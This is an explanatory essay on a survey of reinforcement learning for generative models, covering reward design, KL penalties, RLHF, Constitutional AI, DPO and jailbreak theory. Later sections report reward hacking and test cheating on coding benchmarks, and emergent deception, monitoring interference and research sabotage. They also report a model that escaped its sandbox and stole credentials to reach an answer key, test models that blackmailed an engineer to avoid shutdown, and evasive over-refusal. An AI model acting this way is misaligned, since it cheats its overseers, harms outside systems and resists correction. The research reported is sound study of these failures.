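# Franceschelli and Musolesi on Reinforcement Learning for Generative AI

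## What is the survey, and how can a generative model be trained by reward?

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a kind of machine learning in which a system learns to choose actions that earn a high numerical score over time. Its early applications included games and robots. Over roughly the past decade, researchers have also applied it to generative models, which write text, compose music, draw pictures and propose new molecules. *Reinforcement Learning for Generative AI* (2024), by Giorgio Franceschelli and Mirco Musolesi, surveys this newer work. It sorts the methods by the purpose of the reward, the number that grades an output or a step toward one.

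Musolesi is a professor of computer science at University College London and, according to the University of Bologna's *Mirco Musolesi* page, has also been a full professor at Bologna since October 2019. Franceschelli completed his doctorate under him in April 2025 and stayed on at Bologna as a researcher. Franceschelli also works on art and copyright, which probably explains why the survey covers brushstrokes and collage as well as chatbots.

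Franceschelli and Musolesi posted the survey on 31 July 2023. The final version came out in February 2024 in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* (volume 79, pages 417–446). It mentions Google's Gemini, a model from December 2023, so it covers literature up to about the end of that year.

Franceschelli and Musolesi wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, theirs was the first survey of RL applied to generative deep learning. Four weeks later, on 28 August 2023, Cao, Sheng and colleagues posted another survey under the same main title, *Reinforcement Learning for Generative AI*. In a February 2025 revision, Cao and colleagues reported finding one earlier survey of the area and complained that it "only investigates three perspectives in terms of objective design". That description fits Franceschelli and Musolesi's survey, so their claim to priority seems sound. The complaint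 is also fair, though limited, because Cao and colleagues cover the use of RL to draw samples from a model and to search for network designs, and neither use obviously fits a scheme organized by the purpose of the reward.

### Why imitation is not enough

Franceschelli and Musolesi take their definition of a generative model from a textbook. An unknown process, P_data, produced a collection of examples, and a generative model is a learned distribution, P_model, that mimics P_data, so its samples should look as if they came from the same process. For a language model, the examples are texts split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and training raises the probability that the model gives to the token that came next in the text.

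Fitting a model to its data works very well, but a model that matches its data perfectly also reproduces the mistakes. A program with one wrong variable name shares nearly all its tokens with the correct version, so a score based on token probabilities barely separates them, although only the correct one runs. Cao and colleagues list other qualities people want from a text generator that fitting the data does not ensure, including diversity, coherence and some regard for morals. Imitation is also poorly suited to drug design, because chemists are looking for molecules that are not in the dataset.

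Franceschelli and Musolesi see two problems with fixing the data: carefully designed datasets are expensive, and some goals cannot be written as the kind of formula that ordinary training needs. They mention cheaper remedies, such as putting a few examples in the prompt, wording the prompt carefully, or training the model a little further on selected material. They consider RL the most promising remedy, and it requires looking at generation differently.

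### Writing as a series of moves

In standard RL, an agent sees the current state of its environment, takes an action, and receives a reward along with a new state. The rule that gives each possible action a probability is the policy. Franceschelli and Musolesi map text generation onto this loop as follows:

| In RL | In text generation |
|---|---|
| Agent | The generative model |
| State | The unfinished text |
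| Action | The next token |
| Reward | A measure of the text's quality |

Suppose the text so far, which is the state, is "The cat sat on the". The model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary and draws "mat", and the state becomes "The cat sat on the mat". Because a language model already outputs these probabilities, it is a policy even before reinforcement learning.

The same scheme covers a painter whose actions are brushstrokes and whose state is the canvas. In his thesis, *Deep Reinforcement Learning and Creativity* (2025), Franceschelli adds the limiting case of a model that produces a finished work in a single action.

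This environment is simpler than a robot's surroundings, because appending a token changes the text only by adding that token. The difficulty is the number of possible texts. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are roughly 10^352 possible summaries of 75 tokens. The reward also often arrives only when the text is complete, which leaves it unclear which of the 75 choices deserved it. RL handles the delay by crediting each action with the return, the sum of the rewards that follow it, usually with later rewards counting for less. If the only reward comes at the end and there is no such discount, every token gets the same credit, including a clumsy word in an otherwise good summary. It takes many samples to detect that word's effect on the reward.

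A designer has to decide what kind of model acts, how an action changes the state, and what earns reward. Franceschelli and Musolesi point out that the task largely determines the first two. For example, if a model composes music note by note, each action adds a note. The designer has more freedom in choosing the reward, and the survey bases its classification on that choice.

### Learning from a score that has no gradient

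Ordinary training needs a loss function, a formula for how wrong the model is. The formula has to be differentiable, which means a computer can work out how quickly the loss changes as each of the model's parameters changes. The gradient collects those rates of change, and training uses it to adjust the parameters to reduce the loss.

Many useful judgments of a model's output have no slope for training to follow. For example, a program either passes its tests or fails, and a reader prefers one of two summaries. A tiny change to one of the model's parameters almost always leaves the judgment the same and very rarely reverses it, and neither result gives a direction for improvement.

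Policy-gradient methods take the slope of something else. The verdict may have no gradient, but the model's own probabilities do. So the procedure is to let the model produce an output, score it, and then shift the parameters to make that output more likely, by an amount proportional to the score. The simplest version is REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. Franceschelli gives its update rule:

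θ_new = θ + η · G_t · ∇ ln π(a_t | s_t, θ)

Here θ is the model's parameters, η is the step size, π is the policy, and G_t is the return that followed action a_t in state s_t. The last factor is the direction in parameter space that most quickly raises the log-probability of the action the model just took. The reward enters only as a multiplier, through G_t, so it doesn't have to be differentiable. It can come from a compiler, a set of music-theory rules or a human rater.

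The logarithm keeps the method from favoring a word just because the model already chooses it often. For example, a model might choose between two next words, one with a probability of 90 percent and the other 10 percent, that both earn a reward of 1. It draws the common word nine times as often. But in a standard two-way model, each draw of the common word shifts the balance toward it by 0.1 of a unit, while each draw of the rare word shifts it the other way by 0.9. These shifts cancel on average, so the model changes in the long run only if the rewards differ.

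These updates are right only on average, and individual ones can be very noisy. If every output scores between 5 and 6, each update raises the probability of whichever output was sampled, and the useful signal is the small difference between large increases. A common solution is to subtract a baseline, an estimate of the score to expect from that state. With a baseline of 5.5, an output that scores 5 becomes less likely and one that scores 6 becomes more likely. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), used in much of the work in the survey, also removes the incentive to change an action's probability too far in one round of updates.

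However the update rule is refined, the model learns only from outputs it samples. A text model with random parameters would produce nonsense for a very long time before it produced anything worth rewarding, so researchers usually start with a model that has already learned by imitation. Franceschelli and Musolesi note that learning without supervision is hard, but that pre-training can keep the model from exploring properly.

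### Keeping the model near its starting point

This kind of training can also fail more crudely. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained a language model to continue passages from books, with a reward from a classifier that rated how positive the text was. They had built the classifier from Amazon reviews, so it could tell positive reviews from negative ones but had not been trained to penalize incoherent text. Trained on this reward alone, the language model produced strings like "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" The text was still gibberish when they added a bonus for varied output.

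Their remedy was to take a deduction from the reward that grows as the trained model drifts from its starting version:

R = r − β log(π / π_ref)

In this formula, r is the original reward, π is the probability that the current model gives to the output, and π_ref is the probability that the starting model gave to it. The coefficient β sets how heavily the formula penalizes drift from the starting model. The average of the log ratio over the current model's outputs is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are, so the penalty is called a KL penalty. The log-probability of a text is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the penalty can be applied token by token, which Franceschelli notes is common.

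In an invented example with β = 0.1 and natural logarithms, output A has a reward of 2.0 and is now 4 times as likely as it was under the starting model. The logarithm of 4 is about 1.39, so the penalty is about 0.14 and A's net reward is about 1.86. Output B has a higher reward, 2.3, but its log ratio is 8, so it is now nearly 3,000 times as likely as it was. Its penalty is 0.8, which leaves a net reward of 1.5. Because A's net reward is higher, further training will tend to move probability from B toward A.

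A log ratio of 8 is realistic. When Ziegler and colleagues trained a model to write continuations with positive sentiment, they let the average log ratio reach 10, even though the continuations were only about 24 tokens long. Their software held the average there by adjusting β during training, by at most 2 percent at a time.

The choice of β can reverse the result. Ziegler and colleagues used 0.1 for summaries of news articles but 0.03 for summaries of Reddit posts. At 0.03, A scores 1.96 after the penalty and B scores 2.06, so B wins. Their paper also gives a formula for the best possible policy under the penalty, which multiplies the starting model's probability for each output by e^(r/β) and then rescales the results to sum to one. B's advantage of 0.3 in reward should therefore multiply its odds against A by about 20 when β is 0.1, and by about 22,000 when β is 0.03. With either value,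 an output that the starting model could never produce stays impossible.

According to Ziegler and colleagues, the penalty discourages the model from putting all its probability on a few outputs and keeps it within the range of outputs where the reward is still valid. In their style experiments, the penalty was also part of the task, because people compared continuations only on style and the penalty had to keep the text coherent and on topic.

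The pull toward natural language does not make the text good, as the same team found when a bug reversed the sign of the reward but left that pull in place. The human raters had been told to mark sexually explicit text very low, so the model learned to write only such text, in fluent English, whatever the prompt. The training ran overnight while the researchers slept, and they noticed only when it had finished.

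The penalty remains a standard part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where the reward comes from a model trained on people's preferences. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, explains that without the penalty, training can collapse onto a narrow set of high-scoring responses that exploit the reward model's errors.

Other kinds of reward may need the penalty less. In one experiment in *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025), the researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, on mathematics problems with the penalty switched off. Under GRPO, a policy-gradient method that compares several answers to the same question, average accuracy across five sets of problems rose from 41.5 to 54.0 percent. Accuracy with and without the penalty differed little for every method they tried. A likely reason is that a reward based on a known correct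 answer is harder to exploit than one based on a learned model of taste, though an experiment with one small model on one kind of task can't settle that.

### The three purposes

Franceschelli and Musolesi divide the uses of RL in generative AI into three, according to the purpose of the reward. In mere generation, the reward replaces the usual imitation loss, and the aim is still to produce convincing examples of the domain, even where no differentiable loss is available. In objective maximization, the model must also score well on something a program can compute, such as a translation metric or a chemical property. This exposes it to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. The third purpose is to improve characteristics that are hard to quantify, such as helpfulness, creativity or agreement with human values. The reward then usually has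 to come from a model trained on human or AI judgments.

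## What happens when the reward can be written down?

In mere generation and objective maximization, a program can usually compute the reward during training without human input. Five systems from 2015 to 2023 show how researchers used such rewards and why ordinary training would not have worked.

### From translation scores to denoising steps

Researchers often grade machine translation with BLEU, which measures how many short runs of words the output shares with a human translation and penalizes output that is too short. They often grade summaries with ROUGE-2, the fraction of the reference summary's pairs of adjacent words that also appear in the system's summary. The usual training taught models only to predict the next word, but in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015) trained on the scores themselves. Neither score has a gradient,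 so they used REINFORCE and gave the reward once the text was complete.

They also wanted to fix what they called exposure bias. During next-word training, a model always continues correct human text, but in use it continues its own text, so its mistakes accumulate. Mixing some of the model's own words into the training text doesn't fully solve this. Suppose the reference is "I took a long walk" and the model has written "I took a walk". The target for the next word is still the fifth word of the reference, so training pushes the model toward "I took a walk walk". Scoring the whole sentence avoids this problem.

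MIXER, a method from Ranzato and colleagues, starts with a model that has learned by imitation and gradually switches to training it with REINFORCE. They tested it on summarization, translation and image captioning. Even when MIXER took only the most likely word at each step, it was competitive with ordinary models that searched through ten candidate sentences at once, and it ran at least ten times faster.

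BLEU needs a reference text, and there is no reference for a new poem. *SeqGAN* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) takes the reward from a second network instead. A generative adversarial network (GAN) pairs a generator with a discriminator, a network that learns to tell real examples from generated ones. With images, the discriminator's gradient shows how to adjust each pixel slightly to make the picture look more real. That doesn't work for text, because there is usually no word that corresponds to a slight change in another word. SeqGAN instead uses the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a finished text is real as the reward. It scores an unfinished text by completing it several times and averaging the results, which gives an estimate of how much each word helped.

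Seventy experts on Chinese poetry judged 60 poems, a third of them written by people. They took SeqGAN's poems for human work 54 percent of the time, compared with 42 percent for a model with ordinary training and 60 percent for the poems people had written. But when Yu and colleagues trained the generator for too long between updates of the discriminator, the discriminator's scores became misleading.

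Guimaraes and colleagues (2017), in *Objective-Reinforced Generative Adversarial Networks (ORGAN) for Sequence Generation Models*, added a second goal to SeqGAN. They wrote molecules as SMILES strings, a notation that spells out a molecule's structure in text. One of their goals was drug-likeness, an estimate of whether a molecule is a viable candidate for a drug. *ChemGAN challenge for drug discovery* (2017) gives the formula:

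R = λD + (1 − λ)L

D is the discriminator's probability that the string is real, L is the drug-likeness score, and λ is a weight between 0 and 1. At λ = 1 the method is SeqGAN, and at λ = 0 it is RL on drug-likeness alone. This reward favors promising molecules, whereas ordinary training would reproduce the dataset's mix of promising and useless ones. ORGAN also penalizes duplicates, because a generator could otherwise get a high reward by repeating one good molecule.

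In *CodeRL*, Le, Wang and colleagues (2022) ran each generated program against unit tests, which check that a program gives the right output for a given input. A program scored −1.0 if it didn't compile, −0.6 if it crashed, −0.3 if it ran but failed a test, and +1.0 if it passed every test. Next-word training doesn't use these results. A second network, the critic, learned to predict the test result from the code, and its predictions provided feedback on individual tokens. The model solved a little over 2 percent of the programming problems in the APPS collection on the first attempt and over 20 percent within 1,000 attempts, both records at the time.

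*Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black et al., 2023) extends the approach to images with a method called DDPO. A diffusion model starts with random noise and removes a little of it at each step until a picture remains. DDPO treats each denoising step as an action and gives the reward when the picture is finished. One reward favored pictures that compress into small JPEG files. File size has no gradient, but policy-gradient methods still work because the model supplies a probability for each denoising step.

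### Where the classification blurs

| Method | What earns reward | What computes it | Category in the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIXER | Overlap with a human text | A formula | Objective maximization |
| SeqGAN | Looking real | A learned discriminator | Mere generation |
| ORGAN | Looking real and, for example, being drug-like | A discriminator and a scoring function | Objective maximization |
| CodeRL | Passing unit tests | The tests, plus a learned critic | Mere generation |
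| DDPO | For example, a small file or a pleasing picture | A file-size count or a learned model | Objective maximization |

Franceschelli and Musolesi put CodeRL under mere generation because they treat correctness as part of belonging to the domain of programs. That is defensible, but it's an odd fit. A broken program can closely resemble the programs in the dataset, which is why Le and colleagues turned to tests. Researchers also evaluate code models by the share of problems for which their code passes the tests. CodeRL therefore trains on its own evaluation metric, as MIXER does, and Franceschelli and Musolesi put MIXER under objective maximization.

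The survey puts DDPO under objective maximization, but one of DDPO's rewards is an aesthetic score from a model that learned from people's ratings of pictures. Such a reward seems to belong with the characteristics that are hard to quantify. The same category includes ReLeaSe, a system for designing molecules that takes its reward from learned predictors of chemical properties.

Sorting by purpose makes sense for a designer deciding what to build, but it is less helpful for predicting how training will go wrong, which depends heavily on what computes the reward. A compiler reliably detects whether a program compiles, but a learned predictor can be badly wrong about molecules unlike its training data. Franceschelli and Musolesi list Goodhart's law as a limitation of objective maximization only, yet by 2026 much of the best evidence for it came from unit tests, which fall outside that category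 in their scheme.

### Sparse rewards

A reward that arrives only at the end of a long text gives a model little to learn from. Franceschelli and Musolesi suggested making rewards denser, perhaps by adding an intrinsic reward that encourages exploration. The approach that became dominant in 2025 instead keeps the reward as bare as possible and relies on repeated attempts.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, define a verifiable reward as the output of a fixed program that returns 1 if the final answer is exactly right and 0 otherwise. For code, the program runs a set of unit tests. Nobody has to label the model's answers, so developers can train models this way on a very large scale. This method was a main reason for the success of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January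 2025.

DeepSeek used GRPO (group relative policy optimization). The model writes a group of answers to the same question, and the checker gives each one a reward. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage, which replaces the return in the REINFORCE update. For example, rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1 have an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. Training then makes the two correct answers more likely and the two wrong ones less likely. Every token in an answer still gets the same credit.

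Rare successes have a large effect on training. A single correct answer in a group of eight gets an advantage of about +2.65, and each wrong one gets about −0.38. But if all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. If the model answers a question correctly once in 100 tries, this happens in 92 percent of groups of eight. The model also learns nothing from a question it always gets right.

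Developers therefore look for questions that a model answers correctly only some of the time. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) measured how much the reward varied when a model repeatedly tried the same coding task, and treated tasks it always solved or always failed as ones that "teach little". Sparse rewards are now a much smaller obstacle for problems that a pre-trained model can sometimes solve, but they are as large an obstacle as ever for problems it never solves.

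### Can training go beyond the base model?

Franceschelli and Musolesi, citing Choshen and colleagues (2020), also warn that RL may only move probability among tokens that a pre-trained model already favors, because the model mostly samples those tokens.

Yue and colleagues tested a version of this on reasoning by comparing base models with the same models after RL on verifiable rewards. They used pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. The choice of k can change which model scores higher. In an invented example, a base model solves problem A 20 percent of the time and problem B 1 percent of the time. After training, it solves A 90 percent of the time and B never, so its average success on the first attempt rises from 10.5 to 45 percent. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model is almost certain to solve A and has a 92 percent chance of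 solving B, while the trained model can solve only A.

Yue and colleagues tested open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics, programming and problems involving pictures. The models trained with reinforcement learning did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was ahead by about 9 percent at 128 attempts. In one training run, the share of training problems solved in one attempt rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

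With that many attempts, a model might guess the right number. The researchers therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems that the models could solve in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They found at least one sound solution for 24 of the base model's 25 such problems. They also reported that the base model assigned high probability to the trained model's answers, but this evidence is weaker because it comes from two competition problems, with 16 answers from each model.

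Six algorithms, including PPO and GRPO, gave similar results. A small KL penalty left pass@1 about the same but lowered pass@128 considerably. This is surprising because the penalty pulls the model toward the base model, which does better with many attempts. Training on a stronger model's solutions did raise the whole pass@k curve, presumably because they contained reasoning the smaller model would rarely have produced itself.

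This is good support for the survey's warning, but it has limits. Someone who can't check 256 answers is better off with a model that gets the first one right, even if the base model could in theory solve more problems. Yue and colleagues also restricted their conclusion to current methods. Sampling 32 answers per question during training instead of 8 improved pass@k slightly, and they left open whether a model with much more training would eventually overtake the base model.

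*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues the opposite. A curriculum, the remedy in its title, usually means starting with easier problems and moving on to harder ones. This is a plausible way around the blind spot in GRPO, because practice on easier problems could help a model sometimes solve a problem it had always failed, and the reward for that problem would then start to affect training. The leading laboratories also now train much larger models on tasks with many steps, which Yue and colleagues suggested might be what was missing, so their result shouldn't be taken as a limit on those models.

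### Goodhart's law and unit tests

Franceschelli and Musolesi raise Goodhart's law mainly as a problem of evaluation. If BLEU is the reward, a high BLEU score is no longer good evidence of a good translation, so researchers need a new metric. The same thing has happened with code. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 30 tasks, from writing a parser to building an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests that checked each feature separately, but not a second set that combined the features as a real user would. Every leading agent did about as well as possible on the visible tests but worse on the hidden ones, and the gap was larger for smaller models.

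Part of such a gap may be ordinary bugs. Other evaluators have caught models cheating outright, which is the more familiar kind of reward hacking. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning the length of software task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. The model exploited flaws in the test environment, or used methods that the task ruled out, more often than any other public model METR had tested in that setup. The estimate depended almost entirely on what METR did with those attempts:

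| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours |

METR didn't consider any of these a robust measurement. The middle figure has a 95 percent confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours.

Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, reports a similar finding from the software company Cursor, which had a model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a popular coding benchmark. The reviewer judged that 63 percent of the successful attempts had retrieved a known solution. Even after Gui removed every known leak from 20 hard tasks and blocked network access, nearly every model tested still looked for the solution, mostly on the hardest tasks. Gui attributes this to earlier training in environments that did leak answers. That's a reasonable guess, but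 the experiment only observed finished models, so it can't show what caused the behavior.

In Anthropic's study *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues gave models knowledge of some reward hacks and then trained them on real coding environments from the company's own pipeline. The models learned to hack, and they also began to behave badly on unrelated tests. According to Rogero's summary, deception, interference with monitoring and sabotage of safety research all became much more frequent. Further training on human feedback removed the bad behavior from casual chats but not from more complex tasks.

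In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce this with four open models. Their prompt described the hacks and asked the models not to use them, but under most settings the models learned to use them anyway. The wider misbehavior was much less consistent. In the worst of these runs, the average rate across the misalignment tests was only 4.0 to 6.4 percent. The team also tried to teach the hacks through about 70,000 artificial documents. Two of the four models never learned to hack this way. One small model reached a misalignment rate of 12.8 percent, mostly because it framed a colleague in 65 percent of cases on one test.

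Golechha and colleagues also found that with a strong KL penalty, models still learned to hack, but their written reasoning more often described an honest attempt at the problem. That would make the hacking harder to catch by reading a model's reasoning.

In a larger experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026, *training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a model the size of Claude Opus, one of the company's large models, on 80 production environments they knew to be hackable. In simulated cybersecurity tests, the model broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked outside systems to get an answer key. Before this training, the model never made an unauthorized attack, so the experiment gives much better evidence about what causes such behavior than tests of finished models can.

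The damage was also limited. The model appeared well behaved when there was no obvious grader to satisfy, and Qi and colleagues found no evidence of self-preservation or research sabotage, whereas the 2025 study did report sabotage. This difference, along with the mixed results from the open models, suggests that how far reward hacking spreads depends a lot on the details of training, though nobody has yet shown which details matter.

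Better tests and closer monitoring reduce hacking, but Rogero found no method that stays reliable as models improve. One of the more successful methods is inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that hacking is acceptable. The model is then following instructions when it hacks, which seems to keep hacking from leading to worse behavior. Researchers don't understand well why this works, and later experiments have found gaps in the protection.

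## How does the survey treat alignment through human and AI feedback?

Franceschelli and Musolesi put alignment with human values in their third purpose because users usually have only an implicit understanding of what they want. People can often recognize a good answer without being able to say exactly what makes it good, so a designer can hardly write a reward function for it. Automatic scores such as BLEU don't always agree with human judgment either, so the reward usually has to come from people's judgments.

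### From comparisons to a reward

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues asked people to compare records of what an RL agent had done. They trained a reward model to give the preferred record a higher score, while the agent learned from those scores and produced new behavior for people to compare. Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts in 2020. Two years later, OpenAI used it to make GPT-3 follow written instructions. Franceschelli and Musolesi describe the procedure for the resulting model, InstructGPT, which OpenAI also used for ChatGPT:

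1. People write examples of good answers, and the model learns to imitate them.
2. The model writes several answers to a prompt, and a person ranks them.
3. A reward model learns to predict the rankings.
4. PPO trains the language model to earn a high score from the reward model, minus a KL penalty.

The third step needs a way to turn rankings into numbers. A ranking of four answers contains six comparisons between two answers, and the standard formula gives the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B:

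P(A over B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here r_A and r_B are the rewards for the two answers. If the rewards are equal, each answer has a 50 percent chance of being preferred. The higher-reward answer has a 73 percent chance if the gap is 1 and an 88 percent chance if it is 2. Training adjusts the reward model to maximize the probability of the choices people made. The formula is differentiable, so the reward model can be trained with ordinary gradient-based methods.

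### Replacing some of the raters

Franceschelli and Musolesi also discuss feedback from AI. Their main example is Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic that guides training with a short list of written principles. They wrongly describe it as training a harmless assistant "without any human feedback". Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) removed the human labels for harmlessness but kept those for helpfulness. Their reward model learned from 182,831 AI comparisons and 135,296 human ones, so people still supplied over 40 percent of the comparisons. The mistake is understandable, because the abstract of *Constitutional AI* calls the list of principles the only human oversight.

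The method starts with a model that RLHF has made helpful, even with harmful requests. The model answers a prompt designed to provoke a harmful response, then criticizes its answer according to a randomly chosen principle and rewrites it. It repeats the criticism and rewriting several times. A pre-trained model then learns from the rewritten answers and ordinary helpful ones.

In the RL stage that follows, the newly trained model writes two answers to each harmful prompt, and another model chooses between them using one of 16 principles. Under one principle, it chooses the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely give. The reward model learns from these choices and from the human comparisons for helpfulness, and the rest of the training works as in RLHF. Bai and colleagues call this RL from AI feedback, or RLAIF.

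The labels are probabilities, and when the judging model reasoned step by step before choosing, it was usually almost certain of its choice. In the preference formula, a label of 99 percent corresponds to a reward gap of 4.6, compared with 0.4 for a label of 60 percent. The researchers limited these labels to between 40 and 60 percent because the trained models otherwise gave more extreme answers.

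Crowdworkers found the resulting assistant less harmful than the RLHF models at the same level of helpfulness, and it almost never gave evasive answers. But too much training made it preachy. It could be overly harsh, or tell people who had asked hostile questions that "you are valid, valued, and cared for". Bai and colleagues recognized this as an example of Goodhart's law.

The survey's description better fits a 2023 experiment by Lee and colleagues, who replaced all the human raters with an off-the-shelf language model for text summarization.

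### Careless, biased and expensive raters

Franceschelli and Musolesi take many of their objections to RLHF from a 2023 review by Casper and colleagues. Human feedback is expensive, and raters can be careless, biased or unrepresentative of the model's users. The survey's suggested remedies include reusing existing ratings, asking people only when the reward model is uncertain, and letting an AI do the rating.

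AI raters reduce the cost of feedback, but someone still has to decide what they should reward. Anthropic's earlier assistant often refused to discuss controversial subjects, and after one objectionable question it could keep giving evasive answers for the rest of the conversation. Bai and colleagues traced this to crowdworkers who had rewarded evasive answers to harmful requests. The workers were probably following their instructions, since they were told only to pick the more harmless answer and a refusal is harmless.

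An AI rater depends just as much on its instructions. Bai and colleagues admit they chose their principles in a "fairly ad hoc" way, and say a wider group of people should develop such principles in future. Written principles are at least easy to correct. When the assistant became too accusatory, the researchers reworded some of the principles and saw an improvement, without collecting new human labels.

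Casper and colleagues also object that comparisons may not show whether an answer is good. The preference formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so adding 10 to both leaves every prediction unchanged. A rater who picks the less dangerous of two dangerous answers therefore gives the reward model the same kind of evidence as one who picks the better of two excellent answers.

### One reward for a divided society

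Franceschelli and Musolesi warn that a single reward function may let majority views prevail disproportionately. The formulas show how large the effect can be. If 70 percent of raters prefer A to B, the reward gap that fits their choices is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The best policy under a KL penalty multiplies the starting odds by e raised to the gap divided by β, the penalty's coefficient. With β = 0.1 and two answers that start out equally likely, the results are:

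| Raters who prefer A | Fitted reward gap | Best odds of A against B |
|---|---|---|
| 51 percent | 0.04 | 1.5 to 1 |
| 60 percent | 0.41 | 58 to 1 |
| 70 percent | 0.85 | 4,800 to 1 |

Nearly a third of the raters prefer B, but the model would give it only about once in 4,800 answers. If β were 1, the odds would be 7 to 3, matching the split among the raters. Real training usually stops short of the theoretical optimum, so these figures indicate which way training pushes the model more than how a finished model would behave.

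The formula also treats disagreement between people as if it were the strength of one person's preference. If 70 percent of responses favor A, the fitted gap is 0.85 whether everyone slightly prefers A, in which case favoring A does little harm, or 70 percent of people want A and the other 30 percent find it offensive.

One answer to this problem is to let users say what they want. The reward model scores an answer together with its prompt, so it can score A higher for one user and B higher for another if their prompts show that they want different things. OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* (March 2026) defends a similar division of authority. The company wants its models to follow instructions from OpenAI, developers and users in a set order of priority, rather than choose which to obey based on OpenAI's view of what is good for society. Otherwise, it argues, OpenAI would be "adjudicating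 morality at a very broad level".

This works well for tone or political emphasis, but less well when people disagree about what a model may do to someone else, because somebody still has to set the limits. Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI project, which the survey mentions in a footnote, asked members of the public to help write the principles, which gives more people a say in the limits but doesn't settle their disagreements.

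### Unfamiliar inputs

A reward model can predict its raters' choices well and still fail on outputs unlike those the raters saw, which leaves the reward open to hacking. Franceschelli and Musolesi cite Tien and colleagues (2023) on this problem. The KL penalty helps by keeping the language model's outputs close to familiar ones. Developers can also collect new comparisons as the model changes, as Christiano and colleagues did.

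Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, describe a failure of this kind at Anthropic. When the company trained its Claude 4 models, nearly all of the safety training consisted of ordinary chats. In later tests, which used fictional situations where the models could act through software tools, some models blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers tried to build better training data by selecting transcripts in which the model behaved well. Using the reward model from RLHF to choose the transcripts worked even less well than asking a language model to judge them. The researchers think the reward model was poorly calibrated about good behavior in such situations.

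Franceschelli and Musolesi point to methods that do without a separate reward model. The best known is direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. It starts from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty and solves it for the reward:

r = β log(π / π_ref) + a constant

As before, π and π_ref are the answer's probabilities under the current and starting models. The constant is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from another. Putting this into the preference formula gives:

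P(A over B) = σ(β log(π(A) / π_ref(A)) − β log(π(B) / π_ref(B)))

Every term on the right-hand side comes from the language model and its starting version, so developers can train the language model directly on people's choices, using ordinary gradients. They don't need a reward model, and the language model doesn't have to generate new answers during training.

This makes training simpler, but the preference data are still an imperfect proxy for what people want. If 70 percent of raters prefer A, the expression inside σ has to equal 0.85. With β = 0.1 and a model that starts out equally likely to produce A or B, that again gives odds of 4,800 to 1. If the raters are unanimous, the formula fits best when the gap is infinite, so the pressure to make B less likely never quite ends, whatever the value of β. In its basic form, DPO also learns from a fixed set of comparisons, so nobody corrects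 the model when it starts to produce something new.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) also suggests that the quality of the reward matters more than the choice of algorithm. It derives the maximum reward a model can gain for a given amount of drift from its starting version. Best-of-N, a simple method that generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest reward, comes close to that limit. However, the limit assumes an ideal reward model, which does not exist in practice.

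### Are aligned models easier to jailbreak?

A jailbreak is a prompt that makes an aligned model behave in ways it was trained to avoid. Franceschelli and Musolesi write that jailbreaks are more likely to work on aligned models than on unaligned ones, because a model that learns a behavior also learns its exact opposite. This is called the waluigi effect, after Luigi's villainous counterpart in Nintendo's video games. They rely on a theoretical paper and a forum post, neither of which establishes the claim.

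*Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, by Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), treats a language model as a mixture of a well-behaved component and an ill-behaved one. A prompt changes the weights of the two components, much as evidence changes the odds of a hypothesis. The paper proves that if the ill-behaved component has any weight and is different enough from the other, some prompt will bring out the bad behavior. Training that makes bad behavior rare without eliminating it therefore cannot make a model completely safe.

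As a simplified example, suppose the ill-behaved component has a weight of 1 in 1,000, and each sentence of a hostile prompt multiplies its odds by e, about 2.7. The two components become equally likely after about seven sentences. If alignment reduces the initial weight to 1 in a million, the attack is harder but still takes only about 14 sentences.

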